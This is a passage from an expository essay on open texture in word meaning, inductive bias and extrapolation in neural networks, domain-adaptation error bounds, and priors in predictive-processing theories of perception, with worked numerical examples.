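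Quus differs from the giant cat because competent speakers have no doubt about 68 + 57, and only a philosopher's argument leads anyone to question the answer. Reinikainen (2022), in *Meaning in time*, separates the indeterminacy that speakers meet and deal with in everyday conversation from the kind that Kripke's sceptic invented. The giant cat is also a philosopher's invention, but speakers who met one would be unsure what to call it. Waismann also takes for granted that "cat" clearly applies to ordinary cats, which the sceptic would dispute.

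Shapiro and Roberts say that open texture leads to a general scepticism about meaning only if one insists that meaning and the facts together determine a word's extension in every possible circumstance. Kripke does demand this of "plus", where it is plausible because every pair of numbers has a sum, but it is much less plausible for "cat" or "chair". Shapiro and Roberts suggest that communication requires words to be clear in the situations where people use them, which is compatible with gaps elsewhere. Relaxing the demand does not answer the sceptic, though, because a theory that allows gaps for giant cats must still explain what makes "cat" apply to the next ordinary tabby.

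The sociologist David Bloor, whom Reinikainen quotes, goes further than Waismann. On his view, called meaning finitism, people create meaning as they move from case to case, and only causes such as instinct, training and social pressure limit what they apply a word to. The tabby and the giant cat would then differ only in how strongly these causes push speakers towards one answer. This view loses the contrast Wittgenstein drew in section 142 between cases where we know what to say and cases where we don't.

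Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were closed, but Shapiro (2025) says that this is not quite right. A well-known example is "polyhedron", a solid with flat faces. Euler's formula for polyhedra is

corners − edges + faces = 2.

According to Euler's formula, the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. Two tetrahedra joined along a single edge have 6 corners, 11 edges and 8 faces between them, which gives 3. Either the formula is false or the joined solid is not a polyhedron, and the informal concept of a polyhedron did not settle which. Mathematicians eventually settled it with a set-theoretic definition. Addition on the whole numbers has no such gap, because its definition covers every pair of numbers.

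### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson, in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), imagined a community that has a word for birds and then encounters aeroplanes. Jackman (1999) adapts the story in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. On an isolated island, all the birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves", and they believe equally firmly that all flying things are aves and that all aves are living things. Nothing they have said or done favours "bird" over "flying thing" as a translation of "aves".

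Suppose the first aeroplane an islander sees is flying, so he calls it an ave. When he later sees one on the ground and finds that it isn't alive, he concludes that not all aves are living things. Now suppose the first one he sees is parked. It isn't alive, so he says it is not an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some flying things are not aves. Either way, he thinks he has always used the word consistently and has just learned something about the world. The aeroplanes and his earlier use of the word are the same in both stories, which differ only in whether he first saw an aeroplane flying or parked.

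Jackman gives a parallel from zoology. Naturalists introduced the term "Grant's zebra" in about 1820 for a zebra found in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe. They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. Jackman thinks that if explorers had followed the Kenyan zebras south through this region first, "Grant's zebra" would probably have become the name of the whole species. The sentence "Grant's zebra has striped feet" would then have been false, because the zebras in Zimbabwe do not have striped feet.

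### Decision or discovery

Simon Blackburn's example of "mother" supports the view that people decide such cases. Leaving aside adoption and stepmothers, people could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child and raised it. Now three different women can fill these roles with the help of medicine. A doctor can find out what each of them did, but there seems to be nothing more to find out about which is the real mother. Speakers can choose to count one of them as the mother, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

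Courts often have to make such choices. H. L. A. Hart, who brought open texture into legal philosophy in 1961, discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but a judge may have to decide whether it covers an electric wheelchair. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart was describing something closer to ordinary vagueness in the law than to Waismann's idea. Hart's example still shows that a decision needn't be arbitrary, because a judge can consider what the ban is for.

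The reasons for a decision can also come from a theory. Henri Poincaré noted in 1908 that astronomers used "straight line" for the path of a ray of light. If observations ever conflicted with Euclid's geometry, astronomers could either give up that geometry or say that light does not travel in straight lines. Poincaré was sure that everyone would prefer to keep Euclid's geometry. Physicists later gave it up for good reasons, but the earlier use of "straight line" did not force them to.

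The islander feels that he has found out something about aves, which is evidence for the view that people discover the answer. Many philosophers add that, for words like "gold", a hidden nature settles new cases whatever speakers think. Jackman's argument does not need hidden natures. We already accept that a word's history and other speakers' usage help determine what someone means by it, and he sees no good reason to exclude its future. On his view, called temporal externalism, an islander who comes to apply "ave" to aeroplanes meant "flying thing" all along.

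Jackman denies that backward causation is involved when later use helps determine what earlier speakers meant. A lottery ticket can be the winning ticket when someone buys it, although the draw that makes this description true comes days later. He also holds that a later use shows what people meant before only if it keeps enough of their firmly held beliefs and applications, and no rival use keeps significantly more. For example, "girl" once applied to children of both sexes, and the later restriction to one sex does not mean that earlier speakers were mistaken. Reinikainen rejects the view because he thinks its defenders have not explained what it would be for a later norm to succeed or fail in applying to earlier speech.

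Wilson seems to have preferred a theory on which "ave" at first refers partly to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Some aves are tasty" is therefore true, while "All aves lay eggs" is neither, because it is true of birds but false of flying things, which include aeroplanes. On this theory, the meaning of "ave" changes when the islanders encounter an aeroplane, without their noticing.

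The islander's feeling of discovery is weak evidence, because he would have felt the same if he had reached the opposite verdict. He does discover that aeroplanes fly and are not alive. But if these facts and the earlier use of "ave" are the same in both stories, they can't make one verdict right and the other wrong. Jackman largely accepts this. If the future is open, he says, the meaning of "Grant's zebra" was not yet settled in 1820, and a word that dies out before the crucial case arises never gets a determinate meaning. He and Wilson therefore disagree mainly about how to describe the earlier speech, and neither thinks the islanders' answer was settled in advance.

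Jackman, in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, distinguishes changes of use that people make for the sake of knowledge from changes they make for practical reasons, and applies his theory only to the former. So the theory fits the zebra names better than a court's ruling on wheelchairs. In some cases there may be no answer to whether a word kept its old meaning. Waismann thought the expression "same meaning" was too blurred to settle every such question.

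### When a failure to extend a concept is not an error

An answer is a mistake only if it fails to meet some standard. Suppose that engineers train a network on the islanders' labels before any aeroplane arrives. Being a bird and being able to fly always go together on the island, so something other than the labels will determine how the network classifies an aeroplane. The two-feature classifier had similar training data when it was tested on a dog on snow. But the people who labelled the dogs already had a concept that counts a dog on snow as a dog, so a network that classifies it differently is wrong. The islanders have no such answer about aeroplanes, so a network can include them or leave them out without having failed to learn the islanders' concept.

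This excuse applies only where competent speakers who knew all the relevant facts would still have no settled answer, and most inputs outside a training distribution are not like that. The errors that Li and colleagues' models made on unfamiliar hydrogen compounds were real, because each compound has a formation energy whether or not a model has seen anything like it. Similarly, a dog in a raincoat may be unlike anything in a network's training data, but it is still clearly a dog.

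Death is a less clear example. A network that calls the heart-transplant patient dead is wrong by the current standard, but it is harder to say whether it is wrong by the standard of the nineteenth-century doctors whose records it learned from. Those doctors never had to choose between heart function and brain function as the test for death, so their use of "dead" may not have settled the case.

Anyone who puts an unsettled case into a test has to label it, which means making the kind of decision Hart's judge makes. A model's score on that case measures how well it agrees with that decision. The model can still make other mistakes. If it calls one giant cat a cat and an exactly similar one not a cat, it is inconsistent, like a speaker who names different colours for two cards that look the same. If it reports near certainty that people would agree with its answer, it is wrong about them,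 because they would not know what to say.

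## Inductive bias: what a learner adds to its data

Most new inputs have a right answer, unlike the islanders' first aeroplane, but several rules may fit the training labels and still disagree about that answer. Whatever leads a learner to choose one of these rules over another is its inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). The word "bias" does not imply a fault here. Mitchell also proved that a learner without such a bias can do no better than memorise its examples.

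### Six labelled cases and two unseen ones

Suppose every case has three yes-or-no features, written as 1 or 0. This gives eight possible cases, and a teacher labels six of them.

| Case | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |

Each missing label could be 0 or 1, so there are four ways to complete the table. Each completion corresponds to a rule that fits all six labels. The last two columns below show a learner's score on the unseen cases if it answered 1 for both, or 0 for both.

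| Labels of 110 and 111 | A rule that gives them | Answers 1, 1 | Answers 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 if the first feature is 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | the same, except for 111 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | the same, except for 110 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 0 | 1 if the first feature is 1 and the second is 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% |

A learner that gives different answers to the two cases also averages 50%, and so does one that tosses a coin. This is a small instance of a no-free-lunch theorem. According to Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner averages 50% on unseen examples across all possible problems with two labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for k labels, in which every learner's average error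 is (k − 1)/k, or 90% with ten labels.

Another version of the theorem concerns individual problems rather than an average over problems. For every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly but another learner would make no mistakes.

The theorem applies to any unseen case, including one from the training distribution. In the example, 110 is no more unusual an input than 101, except that the teacher did not label it.

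### Are all completions equally likely?

The average of 50% depends on giving the four completions equal weight. Suppose instead that "1, 1" has a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The learner that answers 1 twice then has an expected score of 80%, and the one that answers 0 twice has 20%.

Starting with equal weights means assuming that the six labels carry no information about the other two. Goldblum and colleagues argue that this assumption is false for real data. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. Fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be compressed by 21 bits or more, so labels drawn uniformly at random almost certainly contain no pattern worth learning.

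Real labels, unlike random ones, can often be compressed. If a network predicts the labels well, one only has to store the network and the corrections to its predictions. Goldblum and colleagues tried this method on tables of data and on a standard collection of small photographs. For the photographs and most of the tables, it compressed the labels to far below the size that random labels would need. The researchers also rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into the shape of images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure.

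This is good evidence against equal weights for the kinds of data that people collect, but weaker evidence about regions where nobody has collected any, because compressible labels can still continue in an odd way there. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" depends on the vocabulary. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, therefore count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

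### Where a network's bias comes from

*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the sources of a network's bias as its architecture, starting weights, optimisation algorithm, training and stopping procedures, weight penalties and loss function. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. If it learns to respond to an ear in one corner, it will respond to the same ear in another without further examples.

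The two-feature classifier shows how the training procedure contributes to inductive bias. Its training data fix only a + b = 1, where a is the weight on shape and b the weight on background. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, 0.5, compared with 0.68 for a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for linear models with at least as many features as examples. Because the preference for small weights makes the two weights equal, the classifier's output for a dog on snow favours neither class.

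The training objective can also change what a network learns from the same data. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe networks that learned to turn statements into questions using a rule based on word order instead of the intended rule, which was based on grammatical structure. Language models trained on the same dataset with a different, more realistic objective learned the structural rule.

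Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, directly measured an untrained network's bias towards simple functions. They used seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible labellings. They drew 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network's weights and recorded the function each one produced, estimating its complexity by how well a standard compression method shortened its list of outputs. Simple functions came up exponentially more often than complex ones.

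These frequencies can serve as a prior, which Bayes' rule combines with the training examples S:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if the function f fits every example, and 0 otherwise.

The examples eliminate the functions that do not fit them. The remaining functions keep their relative probabilities, so any preference between them comes from the prior. Networks trained by gradient descent learned functions of roughly the complexity this calculation predicted.

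To test whether the prior mattered, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained each network on 64 cases and tested it on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker prior made many more mistakes, although both networks fitted the training cases perfectly. When the target was very complex, both did poorly. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fitted the training cases did no better than chance.

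The researchers estimate that the weakened network still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function's probability falls as 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If it falls only as 2⁻⁰·⁸ᴷ, functions 100 bits more complex are together about a million times more probable. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse with wider starting weights, but the researchers could not fully calculate the probabilities for those networks.

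Training can add to this preference. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the ordinary practice of keeping weights small is a strong prior for functions that a short program can compute.

### Pretraining as a learned prior

Pretraining means training a network on a large body of data before training it on the task of interest, which changes the starting weights for that task. Suppose that earlier training left the two-feature classifier with a = 0.6 and b = 0. Gradient descent on the new data adds 0.2 to each, so the classifier finishes at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. It now classifies a dog on snow as a dog because of the earlier data.

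*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman, 2018) discusses the shape bias that networks develop when trained to recognise objects. This is a tendency to generalise by shape, which young children also have when they learn words. It should help a network recognise a dog on snow, but could mislead it about a category defined by colour or material.

It is harder to say how much pretraining contributes to the preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave simple number sequences exponentially higher probabilities than complex ones, and that this preference was stronger in larger variants. Untrained models of the same type already had the preference. Comparing the variants also does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

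### Does simplicity explain success?

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by the simplicity of the whole class of functions that a learner could return. If the class can fit few enough labellings, a model's error on a large training sample will probably be close to its error on new examples from the same distribution. This guarantee holds for a small class even if its individual functions are complicated, but it does not hold for the family sin(αx), which can fit too many labellings despite having only one adjustable number.

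Neural networks don't fit this explanation well. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, and networks still fitted them almost perfectly. The class of functions they can learn is therefore very large, yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. Many researchers respond that training picks out a simple function from the enormous number that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. They think that appealing to "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the problem look like a familiar principle of method.

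Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that suitable theorems have existed for decades. One of them says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in a countable class satisfies

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples, P(h) is a prior chosen before seeing them, and error is the share of wrong answers. Take 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If the prior gives the trained network a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as it might for a network that compresses to about 1,000 bits, the last term is 0.08. The guarantee is then useful, however many functions the class contains.

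Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is small because of the prior. With the same network and examples but a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the last term becomes 0.83, which guarantees almost nothing. Nobody can make the bound small for every function at once, because the probabilities have to sum to one. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but networks do turn out to be compressible under priors fixed in advance, and this is a discovery about networks and real data even if no theorem required it. Why real problems suit the prior remains unexplained. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the way people collect and organise data may be part of the reason. If so, there is less reason to expect simplicity to work on data that nobody has organised in that way.

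Wilson's bound also assumes that new examples come from the training distribution, so it does not cover the dog on snow.

### Hard limits and soft preferences

A hard bias makes some functions impossible for a learner to represent. A soft bias leaves them available but favours others. Wilson illustrates the difference with curves fitted to points. A learner restricted to straight lines can never fit a bend. A learner with all the powers of x up to x¹⁵ can fit one, but a penalty can make the higher powers expensive:

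loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, the penalty is 4 for a weight of 1 on x² and 32,768 for the same weight on x¹⁵. If the points lie on a line, the learner returns a line, and if they clearly bend, the improved fit is worth the penalty. In Wilson's tests this learner did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-power curve, at every size of training set.

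Engineers can also use a soft bias instead of building in a symmetry. Wilson describes molecular models with a soft bias towards giving the same answer when a molecule is rotated. After training on a small amount of data, these models satisfied the symmetry almost perfectly. When the symmetry held only approximately, they did much better than models constrained to satisfy it exactly.

Futrell and Mahowald argue that soft preferences explain more about how large networks learn language than hard limits do. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz object that every learner has a hard limit, since none can represent a function that no computer could calculate. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but reply that such a limit excludes almost nothing of interest. They cite an experiment in which language models learned English more easily than any of several artificial variants with rules unlike those of any human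 language. A hard bias against such rules would have made the variants impossible to learn, but they were only harder to learn than English.

A soft bias has the advantage that data can override it. Where there are no data, the network's answers depend on the bias as completely as they would on a hard limit. An engineer can correct the soft bias, but not the hard limit, by adding examples.

### Far from the data

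The most common non-linear function in a network's units is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of a ReLU network's output is therefore made of flat pieces joined at creases. In any direction, the graph continues in a straight line beyond the last crease.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along any line out from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments, the outputs became almost exactly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range. Suppose a network has learned x² up to x = 4 and continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 8. At x = 10 it gives 16 + 8 × 6 = 64, but the correct answer is 100.

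Extrapolating in a straight line is correct when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a network learns a linear target everywhere if it has enough training examples and the data extend in every direction from the origin. The network often failed when one feature never varied in training, which they compare to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that take images or text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best single answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the mix of labels in the training set, so if 70% of the training images were cats, the output drifts towards a 70% probability of "cat". The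 pattern appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, but not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network.

Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals in the later layers, because those layers' weights respond mainly to patterns found in the training data. As these signals weakened, the output depended increasingly on constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues used this to build a more cautious classifier. It predicted the reward for each possible answer and for abstaining, where a right answer received 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for naming any one of them is −3.5, so a network whose predictions move towards the average rewards will abstain.

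The results of 2020 and 2023 are compatible. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, point out that when inputs have very many dimensions, a ReLU network can stay nearly constant until they become quite large. They also show that layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals within a layer to a standard average and spread, strongly affects how a network extrapolates. In theory, a very wide network's prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples, and the architecture determines how similarity is measured. Layer normalisation bounds these similarities, which can otherwise grow without limit as inputs get larger, and so it also bounds the average prediction over random starting weights.

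Ziomek and colleagues tested this on a measure of protein structure, training on proteins with small surface areas and testing on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50 on the larger proteins, where 1 is perfect, and those without it scored 0.31. On small proteins, all the networks scored about 0.6. The guarantee also depends on gradient descent, since a network with layer normalisation can have other weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give enormous outputs far from that data. A bounded answer can also be wrong, and if the true relation keeps rising, the straight line would be better.

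Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks built from tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, approach constants exponentially fast. According to *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), networks that multiply signals together can extrapolate as polynomials.

*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares these continuations by predicting how far the ground will sink under a load. Three networks learned from the first two years of measurements and then predicted up to year ten. All three fitted the training period to within about 2 to 3 millimetres. Over the later years, the ReLU network's typical error was 104 millimetres, because it predicted that the ground would keep sinking at a constant rate. The tanh and sigmoid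 networks' predictions levelled off too early, with typical errors of 32 millimetres. The two years of measurements gave no reason to prefer one network to another, so the choice of activation function determined the forecast.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues conclude in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This explains why ReLU networks succeed on linear targets and fail on curves. The criterion is plausible when answers must be exact at any distance from the training data, but many uses don't require that. The protein predictions improved without matching any underlying law, and most of Li and colleagues' tests on crystals turned out to be easy. It is also unclear what the criterion would require for "dog", since nobody has a formula for the process that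 makes something a dog.

Rocha and colleagues also found that distance from the data is a poor guide to whether the data determine an answer. For one mathematical function, a model that had recovered the exact rule could identify 56.3% of distant test points as having answers determined by the training data. Groups of ordinary networks were confidently wrong about those points, and methods that measure uncertainty by distance rated them the most uncertain. Whether examples determine an answer depends on which rules the learner considers.

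### A bound on error in a new domain

Shai Ben-David and colleagues asked what anyone can guarantee about a model that learns in one setting, the source domain, and then works in another, the target domain. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives their result for a classifier h from a class H:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The divergence d compares the inputs of the two domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all such pairs. Estimating d takes only unlabelled inputs from both domains. The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of h*, the classifier in H for which this sum is smallest.

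The proof is short:

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source inputs plus ½d.
3. On a source input they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.
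4. Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

λ cannot be calculated from source data because one of its two terms is the error on target labels. Suppose the source contains dogs on grass and other animals on snow, while the target contains dogs on snow and other animals on grass. Let H contain only the rule that sorts by background. Its source error is 0, and d is 0 because H has no second rule to disagree with it. On the target, the rule is always wrong if the labels follow shape, which makes λ 1, and always right if they follow background, which makes λ 0. The source data and the unlabelled target photographs are the same in both cases.

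If H also includes the rule that sorts by shape, λ is 0 in both situations, because one of the two rules is now right throughout. But the rules never disagree in the source and always disagree in the target, so the uncertainty moves from λ to ½d, which is now 1, and the bound again guarantees nothing.

Engineers sometimes try to reduce d by training a network to ignore whatever distinguishes the two domains. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that this is not enough if no single classifier does well in both. The training can also do harm, because the network may discard features that the labels depend on. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the best joint error was much higher on features trained this way than on features from an ordinary pretrained image network.

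*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a term for the distance between the two domains' labelling rules. This makes the bound easier to interpret, but measuring the distance still requires target labels. Researchers usually assume that λ is small, meaning that some available rule classifies both the old and the new cases nearly correctly. That assumption is itself an inductive bias. If the target domain consisted of Waismann's giant cats, λ would be undefined until someone decided how to label them.

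## Priors in predictive-processing accounts of the mind

People also need expectations to judge a new case from limited evidence. A pale shape in a field could be many different objects, so someone who sees it as a sheep is relying on more than the light that reaches the eye. In the nineteenth century, the scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is an unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. Predictive processing is a recent theory of this kind, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and adjusts itself when the predictions fail. Some of its supporters hope it will explain thought and action as well as perception.

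### How predictions and errors combine

The theory says that the brain contains a generative model, which is a model of how causes in the world produce sensory signals. Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, gives the relation in a simplified form:

s = g(c) + ω,

where c stands for the hidden causes, s for the signals, g for the function that turns causes into signals, and ω for noise. With an estimate of c and of g, a brain can work out what it should be sensing. The gap between this prediction and the actual signal is the prediction error. Revising the estimate of c reduces the error quickly, and this is perception. Revising g reduces it over a longer period, and this is learning. A person can also move so that the input comes to match the prediction, which is how the theory explains action.

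The brain's model has many layers. Lower layers deal with small, fast-changing details such as edges, and higher ones with larger, longer-lasting things such as objects and scenes. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it and receives only the part it failed to predict. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small network that worked this way and trained it on thousands of unlabelled patches from images of five natural scenes. The first layer learned to respond to edges and bars, and the second to larger combinations of them.

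How far an error changes an estimate depends on precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Suppose someone expects a cup to be at position 0 on a shelf, with a variance of 1, and their eyes report that it is at 8. If both sources of information have bell-shaped (Gaussian) uncertainty, Bayes' rule gives

estimate = prior mean + w × (signal − prior mean),

w = prior variance / (prior variance + signal variance).

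| Variance of the signal | Precision of the signal | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

The prediction error is 8 in both rows. In poor light, where the signal is unreliable, the person sees the cup near its usual place, while in good light they see it close to the position the signal indicates. The theory therefore implies that people will mistake an unfamiliar case for a more familiar one unless they trust the signal. Repeated looks can make up for poor light, since averaging 16 independent signals with a variance of 4 reduces the variance to 0.25. Wiese points out that a brain could do this calculation without representing any probabilities, because it only has to compute a weighted average.

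The uncertainty of the new estimate depends only on the two variances, so it is the same after a signal of 8 as after a signal of 0. If the assumptions in the first row were right, a signal at least 8 away from 0 would occur only about once in 3,000 times. A system could treat such an unlikely signal as evidence that its assumptions were wrong, but the formula does not require this.

Williams (2018), in *Predictive coding and thought*, explains why real perception needs a more flexible way to weight errors. If each estimate becomes the prior for the next signal, the prior keeps getting more precise. With a signal variance of 4, the weight on the error falls from 1/5 to 1/6, then 1/7, and after 95 signals it is 1/100. If someone then moves the cup, the next signal will hardly change the estimate. The higher layers must therefore also predict how reliable the signals are and how quickly things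 change. A person might learn, for example, to trust their eyes less at dusk. These expectations can also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and the person will then give too much or too little weight to the errors that could have corrected them.

### Hyperpriors

A hyperprior is an abstract expectation that shapes more specific priors. A standard example is the expectation that only one object can be in one place at a time. Hohwy and colleagues used it in 2008 to explain binocular rivalry, which happens when an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other. People mostly see the house for a while, then the face, then the house again, with only brief mixtures of the two. On this explanation, seeing the house leaves the signals from the face unexplained, so errors build up until the brain switches to the face, which leaves the signals from the house unexplained. A stable blend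 would explain all the signals, but the hyperprior makes it extremely improbable. The expectation works well for ordinary houses and faces, and it misleads people here only because each eye gets a different picture.

Theorists disagree about where hyperpriors come from. Swanson (2016), in *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant*, compares them to space and time in Kant's philosophy, which are forms that the mind imposes on experience. Kant thought these forms came before all experience, whereas predictive-processing theorists put more emphasis on learning. In a layered model, the higher layers supply the priors for the lower ones, so the brain can learn both levels from the same signals. Swanson adds that some priors may be innate, shaped by the experience of earlier generations. Clark has suggested that the form in which the brain represents probabilities may itself act as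 a hyperprior. The origin matters when the world changes, because new experience should be able to revise a learned expectation but might not be able to revise one built into the brain's architecture.

Wittgenstein's disappearing chair violates one such abstract expectation, that objects go on existing. *Hierarchical surprise signals in naturalistic violation of expectations* reports brain activity in people watching tricks that seemed to break physical principles. Some frontal and parietal areas responded to all the tricks, and more strongly when the viewer was more surprised. Areas further back responded to particular kinds of trick; for example, a region that processes colour responded when something changed colour. The brain can evidently register that an expectation has failed, but a surprised person may still not know whether to call the thing a chair.

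### Measuring people's priors

A viewer who sees a straight edge through a small hole can detect only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, so many velocities fit what they see. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, suggested that people resolve the ambiguity by expecting slow motion. In their displays, a narrow rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally when its contrast with the background is high, but diagonally when the contrast is low. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally in both cases.

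Their model combines noisy measurements of motion with a prior centred on a speed of zero. At low contrast the measurements are less precise, so the prior has more influence, as it did with the cup in poor light. The narrow rhombus then seems to move diagonally because the diagonal motion is slower and still roughly fits the measurements. Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, with 100 presentations each, and asked them which way the shapes were moving. The model fitted their answers closely with one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Making this number ten times larger or smaller did not change the general pattern. The model also explains why low-contrast patterns seem to move more slowly, which may be why drivers speed up in fog.

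Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that slow motions are more common. They assumed the prior and found that it explained the illusions. Their simple model also got some details wrong, such as how the total contrast of two patterns affects their apparent relative speed. In *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* (2005), Stocker and Simoncelli refined the model to account for variation between trials as well.

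*Explaining Neural Signals in Human Visual Cortex With an Associative Learning Model* (Jiang, Schmajuk and Egner, 2012) describes a 2010 experiment in which Tobias Egner and colleagues looked for expectations in the brain. Sixteen volunteers lay in a brain scanner and saw a coloured frame for a quarter of a second, then a face or a house appeared inside it. One colour came with a face 75% of the time, another 50% and the third 25%. The volunteers only had to press a button when a picture was upside down, which the colours did not predict. The researchers measured activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces.

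This region's responses to faces and houses were indistinguishable when the volunteers expected a face, and differed most when they expected a house. If the region only detected faces, it should have responded more to faces than to houses by about the same amount whatever the colour of the frame. The results fit the theory if the region's activity is the sum of an expectation of a face and surprise at seeing one. A house in a "face" frame produces a strong expectation of a face but no surprise at one, while an unexpected face produces a lot of surprise. Jiang and colleagues then reproduced the results with a model designed for animal conditioning, which learned what the colours meant within five to ten trials. The fit was very close, but they used four adjustable coefficients to match six averages. Attention in their model also rose with the expectation of a face, although the original study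 had assumed that attention stayed constant.

Later evidence is mixed. *Prediction error processing and sharpening of expected information across the face-processing hierarchy* found a stronger response to unexpected faces in only one of the face-sensitive regions it examined, the back part of the left fusiform face area. *Unsuppressible Repetition Suppression and exemplar-specific Expectation Suppression in the Fusiform Face Area* distinguishes expecting any face from expecting a particular person's face. *Independent Neural Activity Patterns for Sensory- and Confidence-Based Information Maintenance* tested most directly whether people see what they expect. Participants heard a tone that signalled whether to expect a face or a house, then saw an image that could pass for either. They answered "house" 63% of the time, with no significant difference between the tones. When the images were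 clear, participants identified unexpected ones slightly less well than expected ones. A short-term expectation from a cue may be much weaker than one built up over a lifetime.

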